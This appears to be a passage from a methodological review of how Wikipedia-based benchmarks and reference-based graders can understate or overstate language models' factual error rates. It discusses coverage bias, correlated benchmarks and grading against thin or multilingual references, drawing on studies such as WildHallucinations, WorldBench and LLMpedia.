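A test hides risk if the model does worse on the subjects the test leaves out and exaggerates it if the model does better, though the same gap can do both. In *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020) used answers from 402,578 adults in a US telephone survey to calculate what a web survey would have found if every internet user, and nobody else, had taken part. After weighting, 15% of the adults had not used the internet in the previous 30 days.

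| Outcome | Internet users | Other adults | All adults | Error of the web survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health | 14.8% | 38.2% | 18.3% | −3.5 points |
| Current smoking | 15.4% | 19.7% | 16.1% | −0.7 points |
| Binge drinking | 18.6% | 9.0% | 17.1% | +1.4 points |

The web survey would have understated poor health, overstated binge drinking and come close to the truth on smoking, even though the same people were missing each time. The smoking estimate would have been further off within some groups, at 3.7 points too high among adults without a high school diploma and 3.1 points too low among those aged 55 to 64. Gaia and colleagues note that coverage bias depends on the statistic being estimated as well as on the sampling frame. Whether Wikipedia-based tests make models look too safe therefore depends on what the tests measure.

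A coverage gap probably makes evaluations understate the risk of factual errors. In the study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's biographies were far less accurate for rarely mentioned people, and they could be even less accurate for people with no Wikipedia page. A gap may not bias measurements of refusals, since a model that declines to help a stalker may well do so whether or not the victim's town has a Wikipedia article, at least if the request is in the same language.

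For hazardous knowledge, a coverage gap can exaggerate the risk. Suppose a field has 1,000 dangerous facts and the reference texts cover 600 of them. The model knows 420 of those, or 70%, but only 120 of the other 400, because little has been written about them. A test based on the reference texts gives 70%, while the true figure is 54%. But the same test understates the total number of dangerous facts the model knows, because it finds 420 and the model knows 540. Leaving facts out can raise or lower the average, but it can only lower the total. A single missing fact could also matter more than hundreds of others if it is the one an attacker needs. The model may also have learned the uncovered facts from other sources, in which case even the average could be too low.

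To find out which case they are in, testers need a properly weighted c and some evidence about how the model does on uncovered questions. The test results cannot supply that evidence because, as Meng points out, every item in a sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no direct information about the correlation between selection and outcome. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a discussion of surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, explains that analysts can rearrange the identity to calculate the correlation if they already know the true rate. For vaccination, they could use official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but there are no such figures for how often a chatbot is wrong.

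Even a small random sample from outside the corpus would help a great deal. Suppose the testers in the first example ask the chatbot 100 random questions about uncovered subjects and it fails 10. A standard 95% interval for the uncovered failure rate is then about 5.5% to 17.4%. If the 2% rate for covered subjects is exact, the true overall rate is between 3.4% and 8.2%, instead of between 1.2% and 41.2%. Asking more questions about covered subjects could not have narrowed the range this way. The 100 questions must be random, because a set the testers made up themselves would have its own selection bias.

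### Whether a few correlated tests are enough

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few tests might be enough to predict a model's scores on the rest, and gaps in any one test might not matter much. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view, although Wang argues that benchmarks miss a great deal.

Wang took the scores of 148 models, the better-scoring half of a larger group, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. To measure how much independent information the scores contain, Wang calculated their effective dimensionality:

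effective dimensionality = k² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

Here k is the number of tests. The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between tests, and they measure how much of the variation follows each independent pattern. The result would be 1 if all 12 tests ranked the models identically and 12 if the tests were unrelated. The actual result was 4.8, and for the better-scoring models on two other leaderboards it was 2.86 and 4.74. Seven of the 12 tests were enough for what Wang calls 90% coverage.

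Coverage in this sense is the share of the variation in the 12 tests' scores that the chosen tests account for. Coverage of 100% would mean that the chosen tests are as informative as all 12, but subjects missing from all 12 are left out of the calculation. Wang's theory gives an upper limit on how much two models with matching scores can differ, and that limit includes a separate term for abilities that none of the tests measure. Adding more tests of the same kind does not reduce that term. Wang also proposes choosing tests one at a time to gradually close the blind spot, but the choice is limited to existing tests.

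Correlated tests can also disagree about which model is best. Wang split the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, 500 times. The two groups had different top models in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed. The leading models had such similar scores that a small difference was enough to change their order, so this result alone does not show that the tests are poor. On a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, the effective dimensionality for 49 models was 7.12, which suggests that new kinds of test add information. By Wang's description, none of the 12 original benchmarks was a safety benchmark, so safety scores may be more or less closely related than these.

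A high correlation between failure rates on covered and uncovered questions is little help in estimating the size of a risk. If three models fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of covered questions and on 10%, 20% and 30% of uncovered ones, the correlation is perfect and the covered questions rank the models correctly. But every model fails ten times as often on the uncovered questions. The covered questions are therefore enough to pick the safest of the three models, but not to decide whether any of them is safe enough to release.

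Correlation among existing tests cannot show how models would perform on subjects that none of the tests cover. The scores would be the same whether the models failed 2% or 50% of the untested questions. Those who think a few tests are enough can still argue that new benchmarks have usually agreed with old ones, so the next one probably will too. That argument is reasonable for general ability but weaker for tests built from the same few reference texts, because these tests are likely to omit the same subjects and can agree without measuring performance on them.

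To find untested areas, researchers need a list that is independent of the tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared benchmarks that major commercial developers often report with the capabilities named in the EU's Code of Practice for AI, and found that several critical capabilities had no coverage. A language model did the matching and agreed well with human experts (a kappa of 0.79). *Bench-2-CoP* argues that ordinary labelling mistakes would not change the findings of zero coverage, but it left out less commonly reported benchmarks, which may cover some of those capabilities. An independent list can also have gaps. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology gave a similar warning about checking surveys against the census, which also misses people.

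## Which subjects are tested: people, places and things with and without a Wikipedia page

Several teams have taken subjects from sources other than Wikipedia, such as users' conversations or World Bank statistics, to test how models do on subjects that Wikipedia omits or covers poorly. Models generally did worse on those subjects, but how much worse and why are less certain.

### The subjects of popular tests

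Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined 30 widely used tests of question answering and reading comprehension. Most of the tests on encyclopedic subjects used Wikipedia for the questions or the answers. All but one of the 30 were only in English, and none of the teams that built them gave better representation of social groups as a reason.

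Kraft and colleagues used Wikidata to look up the people and places in 20 of the tests. The tests based on Wikipedia had far more men than women. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 tests with enough data. In BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56% of the place names and the United Kingdom 9%. The passages in another test, DROP, are mainly about American football and history.

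The skew also has causes other than Wikipedia. BoolQ's questions came from Google searches, so people's queries can be as concentrated on a few countries as an encyclopedia is. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while only 49 contained a female equivalent. The method may exaggerate the skew, because Kraft and colleagues could only count people and places that have a Wikidata entry. A little-known local politician mentioned in a test, for example, would probably be missing from their figures.

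### Names from users' conversations

The most direct comparison, *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), took its subjects from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-3.5 picked out proper names from the English messages, and GPT-4o checked them and removed those with more than one meaning. The names ranged from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to a driving school and a podcast. The team then searched Google for each name and saved up to ten web pages as the reference for grading.

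This left 7,919 names (7,917 in some parts of the paper), and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page among the saved pages. A test built from Wikipedia would have skipped about half of these subjects, though not necessarily half of users' questions, since a few famous names may account for many of those questions. The share without a Wikipedia page was probably higher before the team dropped names for which it found no usable web page, since few of those are likely to have had a Wikipedia article.

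Zhao and colleagues asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each name, which produced 118,785 answers. A grader based on FActScore split the answers into atomic facts and checked them against the saved pages. The team calculated the share of facts that the pages supported. They also gave each answer a strict score of 1 if every fact was supported, and 0 if any fact was not or the model declined to answer. On the 5,891 names that all of the top five models answered, the pages supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's facts, but only 39.7% of its answers were fully supported.

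All eight models the team compared had lower strict scores on names without a Wikipedia page than on names with one. The drop was largest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but it also appeared in Command R and Command R+, which search the web before answering.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page. That is probably right, but the strict score is a poor measure of how much more, partly because it exaggerates small differences in accuracy. An answer typically contained about 27 facts. If each fact independently had a 95% chance of being right, 25% of answers would be perfect, and at 94% only 19% would be. The strict score also counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that more often admits it doesn't know an obscure name scores lower without making anything up. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer for about 27% of all the names.

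The team also checked three models' answers about 50 names by hand and found that 19% to 27% of the facts the grader had marked as unsupported were not real errors. These rates were similar across the three models, so the ranking is probably fair. But the team did not report them separately for names with and without a Wikipedia page. If the web has less information about the names without one, the grader may have rejected more true statements about them, which would exaggerate the gap.

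Three of the four models with web search did better when they used it, but Sonar-Large did worse. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported facts from the two Command R models and traced 43.7% to answers that departed from a correct source the model had already found. Only 4.2% came from irrelevant search results. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that search systems often miss rare subjects, but Zhao and colleagues were unlikely to see this because they kept only names for which Google had returned a usable page.

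The sample also covers only English messages, and WildChat's users may not resemble chatbot users in general. It contains only proper names, so a question about how to treat a snakebite would have added nothing to it.

### Newer models

That comparison used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current ones. The closest result comes from *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which found web support for 57.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects absent from Wikipedia and contradictions for only 0.6%.

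Recent tests have more often measured the effect of a subject's popularity than the effect of having no Wikipedia page. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used 557 questions based on Wikidata, many of them about the year a university, museum or bridge was founded. How well models knew the answer correlated at 0.50 with the number of Wikipedia editions that had an article on the subject. For 78 questions with data on page views in the English edition, the correlation with views was 0.77, and the number of editions added almost nothing to the prediction once views were taken into account. Models' knowledge of a subject thus seems to depend more on how much interest it attracts than on how many languages have an article about it.

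*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) still follows the older practice of choosing subjects that have a Wikipedia page. For its analysis of Chinese answers, the team sampled 90 subjects from the Chinese Wikipedia, 30 at each of three levels of popularity. Even the subjects in the least popular group, which the paper calls "long-tail", have pages, though these get fewer than 1,000 views a month.

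### Statistics and events by country

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, avoided Wikipedia's choice of subjects by asking the same questions about nearly every country. They took 11 statistics from the World Bank, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, with figures for about 200 countries each. They put the resulting 2,225 questions to 20 models released in 2023 and measured the error of each answer as

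error = |model's figure − World Bank's figure| ÷ the larger of the two figures

A model that answers 30% when the true figure is 40% has an error of 0.25. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and the 15 with the highest were all poor.

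The World Bank publishes these figures for poor countries as well as rich ones, so missing data is not an obvious explanation for the gap. Moayeri and colleagues think many of the models were trained on its data, partly because some answers cited the World Bank (often with a wrong number). They suspect that the amount of other text about a country matters, but they leave the cause open. For carbon emissions per person, the error measure may contribute to the gap, because emissions in the poorest countries are so low that a small mistake becomes a large relative error. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the income groups came in much the same order for the other statistics.

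Web search worked much better here than it did for Zhao and colleagues. It cut one Cohere model's average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. A likely reason is that the World Bank's figures are easy to find for any country, while a little-known podcast has no comparable source.

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested knowledge of events instead. They started from Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events by year, covering 22 countries and the world as a whole from 2015 to April 2025. They then had a language model write questions from the news articles and other sources cited on those pages. This produced 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 translations into the countries' own languages.

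Nine models answered the questions from memory. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States, and the largest gap, for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, was 41 points. Some of the events were too recent for the models to know about, but when everything from 2023 onwards was left out, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind and the largest gap was 40 points. Countries' accuracy rankings correlated strongly with their rankings by economic output (0.73) and only weakly with their rankings by population (0.15).

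The number of events listed varied widely between countries. New Zealand, with 4.6 million people in 2015, had 961 events, while Nigeria, with 191 million, had 319. Per inhabitant, New Zealand had about 125 times as many. The United Kingdom and the United States together supplied 43% of the English questions, so an average over all of them would be a poor measure of performance on most other countries. Papua New Guinea had only 59, so chance alone could shift one model's accuracy there by about 13 points in either direction.

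The test excluded countries with too few listed events. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues grouped countries by number of events, and most African countries were in the bottom two groups. If models do even worse on questions about the omitted countries than on questions about Congo, the true gap is larger than 41 points. In *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) found that models often poorly represent the regions most exposed to natural disasters, so weighting questions by harm could make the coverage error even larger.

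### Facts that only a small edition contains

A small Wikipedia edition may contain facts about a subject that are missing from a larger edition's article on it. Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, looked for such facts in the Cantonese and Bavarian editions. They paired each article with its Mandarin or German counterpart and kept the pairs in which the local article was longer, about 5% of the Cantonese pairs and 4% of the Bavarian ones. Annotators then wrote questions about facts that appeared in the local article's introduction but not in its counterpart's.

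One example is the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance. The Bavarian Wikipedia article explains that its name comes from a song about shepherd girls, but the introduction to the German article doesn't explain the name. When asked in German about the name, the model Qwen2.5-72B answered that it came from a dialect spoken around Vienna and meant something like "here we dance".

The team tested six models, including two that OpenAI released in 2025, on 294 questions from Cantonese articles and 178 from Bavarian ones. It asked the questions in Mandarin and German, first without help and then with the introduction of one of the two articles. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correct answers among the models.

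| Text supplied with the question | Cantonese set | Bavarian set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–20% | 12–24% |
| Mandarin or German introduction | 10–33% | 12–27% |
| Cantonese or Bavarian introduction | 69–89% | 60–81% |

The models evidently understood the questions and, in most cases, the local text, so the main problem was lack of knowledge. A language model graded the answers, and the team found only one error in the 50 grades it checked.

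Fewer than half of the articles were about the regions where people speak Cantonese or Bavarian. The others covered subjects such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect, and the best-performing model did no worse on the local subjects than on the rest. The large editions therefore lack more than local knowledge. But Pei and colleagues did not ask comparable questions about facts that the Mandarin and German articles contain. Some of their questions may be hard because they concern small details, and models might do badly on equally small details from the larger editions. Many of the facts could also appear elsewhere on the web.

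### Why models know well-documented subjects better

Wikipedia depends on published sources, so a well-documented subject is more likely to have an article and be included in a test. A model is also more likely to have learned about that subject from the same sources.

During training, a program adjusts the model slightly after each batch of text so that it predicts the text better. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rarely mentioned facts, states that a fact's expected effect on these adjustments is proportional to how often it appears. A fact that appears once in a million passages therefore has a thousandth of the expected effect of one that appears once in a thousand, and later adjustments can overwrite it. Unusual names are also harder to learn because the software that prepares the text splits them into many small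 fragments, while common English words usually stay whole.

A model that has not learned a fact can still produce a typical answer. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in 18th-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because that is the most likely guess.

In Meng's identity, this link between documentation and learning makes the correlation between selection and failure negative, so the measured failure rate is too low. Badhe and colleagues similarly criticise common benchmarks for drawing on standard exams and Wikipedia trivia, which leaves few questions about local history or specialised techniques.

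The link between frequency and accuracy does not hold everywhere. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested how well models assign standard codes to terms in clinical notes, and found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. However, the team measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a concept that is common there may be rare in the public text that models learn from. Recalling an exact code is also an unusual task, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary factual questions.

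### A missing page or a rare subject

Subjects without a Wikipedia page also tend to be rare, so the drop in *WildHallucinations* could come from their rarity alone. Zhao and colleagues estimated how rare each name was from its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the fragments that make up the name)

They used the model Llama-3-8B for this and sorted the names into six groups, each covering a tenfold range of perplexity. Models without web search did clearly worse on the rarer names, while models with search were less affected.

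Perplexity is only a rough measure of rarity. A product code such as Novaseq6000 looks strange but is familiar to geneticists, and an obscure driving school can have a name made of ordinary words. More importantly, the team analysed perplexity and missing pages separately. To tell the two explanations apart, it would have needed to compare equally rare names with and without a page.

Rarity may not fully explain why models do worse on names without a Wikipedia page. The two Command R models have web search, which made models less sensitive to rarity, yet they still did worse on these names. Perhaps a Wikipedia article is a convenient source, both for the model when it writes an answer and for the grader when it checks one. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only two models and a rough measure of rarity.

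Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026), in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, came closer to the right design. They chose 231 people associated with each of nine languages, 2,079 in total, and matched the groups by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to each person. The scores of 12 models still differed between the groups and were lowest for people associated with Arabic. But everyone in the sample had at least nine Wikipedia pages, so the study cannot show what happens for people with none. The groups may also have still differed in popularity, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that page views predict what models know much better than the number of pages does.

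Badhe and colleagues define long-tail knowledge partly by low frequency, which they call a "necessary but insufficient" condition. Their definition also takes account of language, culture, specialisation and time. Because the condition is part of a definition, it is not evidence that a missing Wikipedia page matters in its own right. They note that researchers have no agreed definition of the term.

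No published study appears to have separated the effect of having no Wikipedia page from the effect of being rarely mentioned. Researchers could test this by taking a model with public training data and comparing subjects with and without a page that appear equally often in that data. The result would help testers predict which subjects without a page are risky, though it would not change the average failure rate on those subjects. If rarity explains the whole difference, a model may do well on a popular software library that has no Wikipedia page but thousands of pages of documentation elsewhere, and badly on a village that has a one-sentence article.

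## Grading answers against an incomplete reference

A test can include a village whose Wikipedia article is one sentence long, for instance if the testers take their subjects from users' conversations. The grader can then confirm very little of what a model correctly writes about the village, so the model's score depends on how the grader treats claims that the reference doesn't mention.

### Two grading rules

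Suppose a model's answers contain 100 factual claims, 90 of them true. With a good reference, a grader can decide 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, so it confirms 72 and refutes 8. With a thin reference, it can decide only 40% of each, so it confirms 36 and refutes 4.

A binary rule, such as the one in FActScore, counts every claim without support as wrong. A three-way rule has a separate label for unverifiable claims, and testers can then leave these out of the calculation. The result is called precision:

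precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + refuted claims)

| Reference | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Binary score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 72 | 8 | 20 | 72% | 90% |
| Thin | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36% | 90% |
| Thin, and exposes only one error | 36 | 1 | 63 | 36% | 97% |

The binary score falls by half between the first two rows, although the model's output is the same. Precision is correct in both rows, but only because the grader could judge the same share of the true claims as of the false ones. In the last row, the grader uses the thin reference and catches one false claim instead of four, so precision rises to 36 ÷ 37, or about 97%.

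More generally, let p be the share of claims that are true, t the share of true claims that the reference confirms, and r the share of false claims that it contradicts. Then

binary score = p × t

precision = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × r)

Precision equals p only if t and r are equal. With a thin reference, r is probably smaller than t, because a grader can refute a claim only if the article contains something incompatible with it. When a model makes up a detail, it will often be one the article doesn't cover.

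Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. Seven were errors that could be spotted only by reading a whole page, often because the page left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One was the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her article didn't mention the film, and the film's article didn't mention her. The binary rule counts this claim as an error, while a strict three-way rule labels it unverifiable and excludes it from the precision score. Inferring an error from an omission is reasonable if an article lists all of someone's films, but not if the article is one sentence long.

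The binary rule therefore understates accuracy on poorly documented subjects, and precision can overstate it. Readers can work out a range for the true share of correct claims when testers report all three labels. If the reference and the grader make no mistakes, the true share lies between the supported share and 100% minus the refuted share. The range is 72% to 92% in the first row of the table and 36% to 99% in the last.

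### Short articles and combined editions

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how much a score shifts when graders use a different language edition of Wikipedia. They adapted FActScore to nine languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali. They usually translate each biography into English and check it against the English Wikipedia. To test the other editions, they took 157 people whose biographies had been fact-checked by humans in Min and colleagues' study. They replaced each English article with a machine translation of the article from another edition, then compared the new scores with the human ones.

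The error was close to zero with the English articles, larger with the French, Spanish and German ones, and larger still with the Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones. It fell roughly linearly as the articles got longer. The team saw the same pattern among people with unusually long articles, but the length of these articles varied widely between editions. Translated into English, the selected Swahili articles averaged about 870 words and the Korean ones about 1,520, while the English articles on the same people averaged more than 5,000.

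Combining editions removed some of the error. When the grader could use the articles from the European languages together, or from all eight languages other than English, the error was again close to zero. With the Asian languages combined, it was still about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lower than with one Asian language alone.

These results probably make the English edition look better than it is. Min and colleagues' annotators used the English Wikipedia to label the facts, so the test measures how closely labels based on another edition match theirs. If a Korean article confirmed a true fact that the English one leaves out, the comparison would count that as an error.

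Everyone in the sample also has an English article, so the test covered people for whom graders hardly need a substitute. A local politician may have only one short article, in one language, which leaves graders nothing to combine it with. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution for such cases.

They also did not deal with editions that contradict each other. *Locating information gaps and narrative inconsistencies* (2024) found that language editions differ greatly in the facts they include, and that the Russian Wikipedia was more likely to highlight unflattering facts about people. If graders accept any claim that at least one edition supports, each added edition helps them confirm more true claims, but its mistakes can also lead them to accept false ones.

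### Searching beyond Wikipedia

In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model, wrote biographies of 32 people in each of three languages. Native speakers graded the same biographies once against a single Wikipedia article in the biography's language and once against the whole internet. The table shows the percentage of facts that the graders found support for.

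| Language | GPT-4, one article | GPT-4, internet | Gemini, one article | Gemini, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4 | 97.3 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Arabic | 81.9 | 90.5 | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| Bengali | 61.2 | 97.5 | 57.8 | 82.0 |

With one article as the reference, both models score lowest in Bengali. When the reference is the internet, they score lowest in Arabic, and their Bengali scores are about the same as their Spanish ones. The values in the paper's appendix differ from these by less than two points, and the order is the same. The appendix also shows that searching the rest of the Bengali Wikipedia raised GPT-4's score only from 60.2% to 60.6%.

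The score leaves out irrelevant biographies, so it does not show that GPT-4 served Bengali speakers as well as Spanish speakers. In a larger set of 100 biographies per language, annotators classed 29 of GPT-4's Bengali biographies as irrelevant, compared with one of its Spanish ones. GPT-4 declined to write about 27 people in Spanish but only three in Bengali. Its relevant biographies also contained fewer facts in Bengali, about 46 each compared with 81 in Spanish.

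When used to grade answers about people, the Spanish and Arabic editions of Wikipedia gave more accurate labels than the English edition for people who were well known locally, but the English edition was better for little-known people from elsewhere. The English edition was better than the Bengali one for every group, including local people.

Having people search the internet for every claim is expensive, so Kim and colleagues also tried three ways to give an automatic grader (Gemini Pro) more information. The grader originally received eight passages from the native-language Wikipedia article. The team increased this to 20 passages, let the grader use Google, or added text on the same point that GPT-4 had written from memory. The table shows how often the grader's judgments of the biographies written by Gemini matched those of the native speakers who had searched the internet.

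| Reference for the automatic grader | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages | 74.3% | 77.9% | 60.6% |
| 20 passages | 77.3% | 79.9% | 69.1% |
| Google search | 83.2% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Passages and GPT-4's text | 84.6% | 83.6% | 74.8% |

Search helped most in Bengali, where the article was the weakest reference. GPT-4's text did slightly better than search in the other two languages, although nobody had checked it for errors. It is still a risky reference for a safety test because models learn from much the same sources. The model under test and the model that writes the reference may share a mistake, which the grader would then mark as correct.

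Search also made the grader accept more false claims in Arabic, which these percentages don't show. Wrongly accepted false claims rose from 4.4% of all claims to 11.5%, while wrongly rejected true claims fell from 17.7% to 8.5%. About 30% of the claims were false, so with search the grader accepted more than a third of the false ones. The model's overall score was 72.3%, close to the native speakers' 69.2%, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. That may be good enough for comparing averages, but not for finding the particular false statements that could hurt someone.

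### What an unverifiable claim means

Saeed and Razniewski applied three-way grading on a much larger scale in LLMpedia. Three models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them. The first article was about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the names a model linked in one article became the subjects of later ones. The list of subjects therefore came from the models, not from Wikipedia.

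Another model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article it checked. It compared them with the Wikipedia article on the subject and labelled each one supported, refuted or insufficient (the project's term for unverifiable). Its instructions were never to treat a claim's absence from the Wikipedia article as a contradiction.

In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, 56.7% of the subjects had a Wikipedia article. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%, and 30.5% were unverifiable. A binary score, which counts unverifiable claims as wrong, would be 68.4%, while Saeed and Razniewski report a precision of 97.1%. Going by the labels alone, the share of true claims could be between 68.4% and 98.8%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

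Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, and conclude that such benchmarks overstate how reliable models are when they write at length. The comparison is weak because every MMLU question has an answer in the key, while Wikipedia lacked the information to check nearly a third of these claims.

Saeed and Razniewski mostly attribute the unverifiable claims to gaps in the reference, and infer that the model has accurate information that the evaluation cannot check. The share of unverifiable claims rose from 4% for subjects one link away from Bush to 43% for those six links away. Over the same distance, the share of subjects with a Wikipedia article fell from 100% to 51%, while the share of contradicted claims never exceeded 2%. But these figures would also fit a model that makes up more details about obscure subjects. Models tend to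 be less accurate on such subjects, and an invented detail would usually be labeled unverifiable, just as a true one would.

Keeping either the text or the reference the same makes it easier to separate their effects. GPT-5-mini wrote articles on 1,000 of the most edited subjects in the English Wikipedia. The grader found 13.3% of the claims unverifiable against Wikipedia, and 23.0% unverifiable against up to three pages per subject from selected websites, such as other encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies. The supported share fell from 86.0% to 76.3%, but precision stayed at almost 99%. The articles were the same in both cases, so the change of reference caused the increase in unverifiable claims.

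When Kim and colleagues graded biographies twice, they found support elsewhere on the internet for more than nine in ten of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies that the Wikipedia article did not support. For Gemini's Arabic biographies, the share was only about one in five.

The models' scores also differed when they were graded against the same Wikipedia articles. For 1,000 subjects that all three LLMpedia models had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of the claims by GPT-5-mini, 85.8% of those by DeepSeek-V3 and 79.1% of those by Llama-3.3-70B. Precision was 98.5% for GPT-5-mini and 95.2% for Llama, so contradicted claims explain only a small part of Llama's lower score. Most of the difference was in unverifiable claims. Gaps in the shared articles cannot explain that difference by themselves. Llama may have made more things up, or it may have included more true details that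 are missing from Wikipedia.

An unverifiable claim can therefore come from a fault in either the model or the reference, and the label alone doesn't show which.

Saeed and Razniewski also had the models write about three topics: ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Fewer than 3% of claims were contradicted for every model and topic. Llama had a higher share of unverifiable claims than GPT-5-mini on all three topics, by 9.6 points on Babylon, 11.3 on civil rights and 12.0 on Dutch colonisation. Because the models chose very different subjects within each topic, this comparison is weaker evidence about the models than the one with shared subjects.

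Dutch colonisation was the hardest topic to verify. On that topic, 35.1% of Llama's claims and 24.8% of DeepSeek's were unverifiable, compared with 17.4% of DeepSeek's claims on civil rights. A binary score would make DeepSeek look much less reliable on Dutch colonisation, but its precision was nearly the same on both topics, at 95.9% and 96.9%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the difficulty to Wikipedia's weaker coverage of regions where people don't speak English. But their percentages include only subjects that have an article, so missing articles cannot be the direct cause. The existing articles would also have to be thinner, which is plausible, but Saeed and Razniewski do not report measuring this.

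The very low rate of contradicted claims is uncertain. A human annotator rechecked 99 of the grader's labels, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 31 of the 33 unverifiable ones. But unverifiable claims outnumbered contradicted ones by about 25 to 1, so even a small error rate among them could change the result substantially. If Wikipedia contradicted one of those 33 claims, the same error rate across the whole sample would raise the contradicted rate from 1.2% to about 2.1%. The published results of the check are also inconsistent, because the agreement rate implies that the annotator confirmed 27 contradicted labels, but the annotator's reported total for that label is 24.

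### How the reference affects rankings of languages

Developers use multilingual scores to decide where a model needs more work, so a ranking that reflects the encyclopedia rather than the model could lead them to work on the wrong language. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had six open models write biographies, in 19 languages, of 485 people who had articles in all 19 Wikipedias. They graded the biographies against the Wikipedia in the same language and, after translating them into English, against the English Wikipedia.

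| Languages | Score against English Wikipedia | Score against own-language Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The groups stay in the same order, but the distances between them change. Low-resource languages are almost 14 points behind medium-resource ones when graded against the English Wikipedia, but only about three points behind when each language is graded against its own edition. Japanese and Chinese do about as well as other high-resource languages against the English Wikipedia, but clearly worse against their own editions.

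Thin articles alone don't explain this pattern, because they should have hurt the low-resource languages most, and those languages lost the least. The quality of the grading also changed with the reference. The grader, a small model called Mistral-7B, had to work in languages other than English only when it used the own-language articles. Chataigner and colleagues note that it often translated facts into English without being asked. Even the English scores differ by 1.5 points between the two set-ups, which gives an idea of the noise.

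Grading every language against the same reference removes one source of unfairness and can produce surprising rankings. When Shafayat and colleagues checked GPT-4's biographies of national leaders against the English Wikipedia, the average score was 62% in Swahili, about the same as in English, and 49% in Chinese. But national leaders are among the best-documented people in any country, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurately GPT-4 writes about less famous people in Swahili.

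Another approach is to use only good articles. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, did this for 30 languages and 11 open models. They chose articles of at least 2,000 characters from editions' better-edited material, and had GPT-4 write questions that each article could answer. The models answered from memory, and a detector compared the answers with the articles and flagged fragments of text that looked made up. Because the detector makes mistakes, the team corrected its count:

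estimated rate = (precision × flagged fragments) ÷ (recall × all fragments)

Here precision is the share of flagged fragments that are made up, and recall is the share of made-up fragments that the detector flags. The corrected rates did not correlate with how much digital text a language has. The lowest was 5.83% for Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and the highest was 16.81% for Hebrew.

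This suggests that thin references account for some of the disadvantage other studies found in low-resource languages. But choosing only good articles removes poorly documented subjects from the test, and models probably do worse on those. The individual rates are also uncertain, because ul Islam and colleagues had human labels for only five languages, which did not include Sindhi or Hebrew. For the other 25, they estimated the detector's precision and recall from mistakes GPT-4 inserted on purpose.

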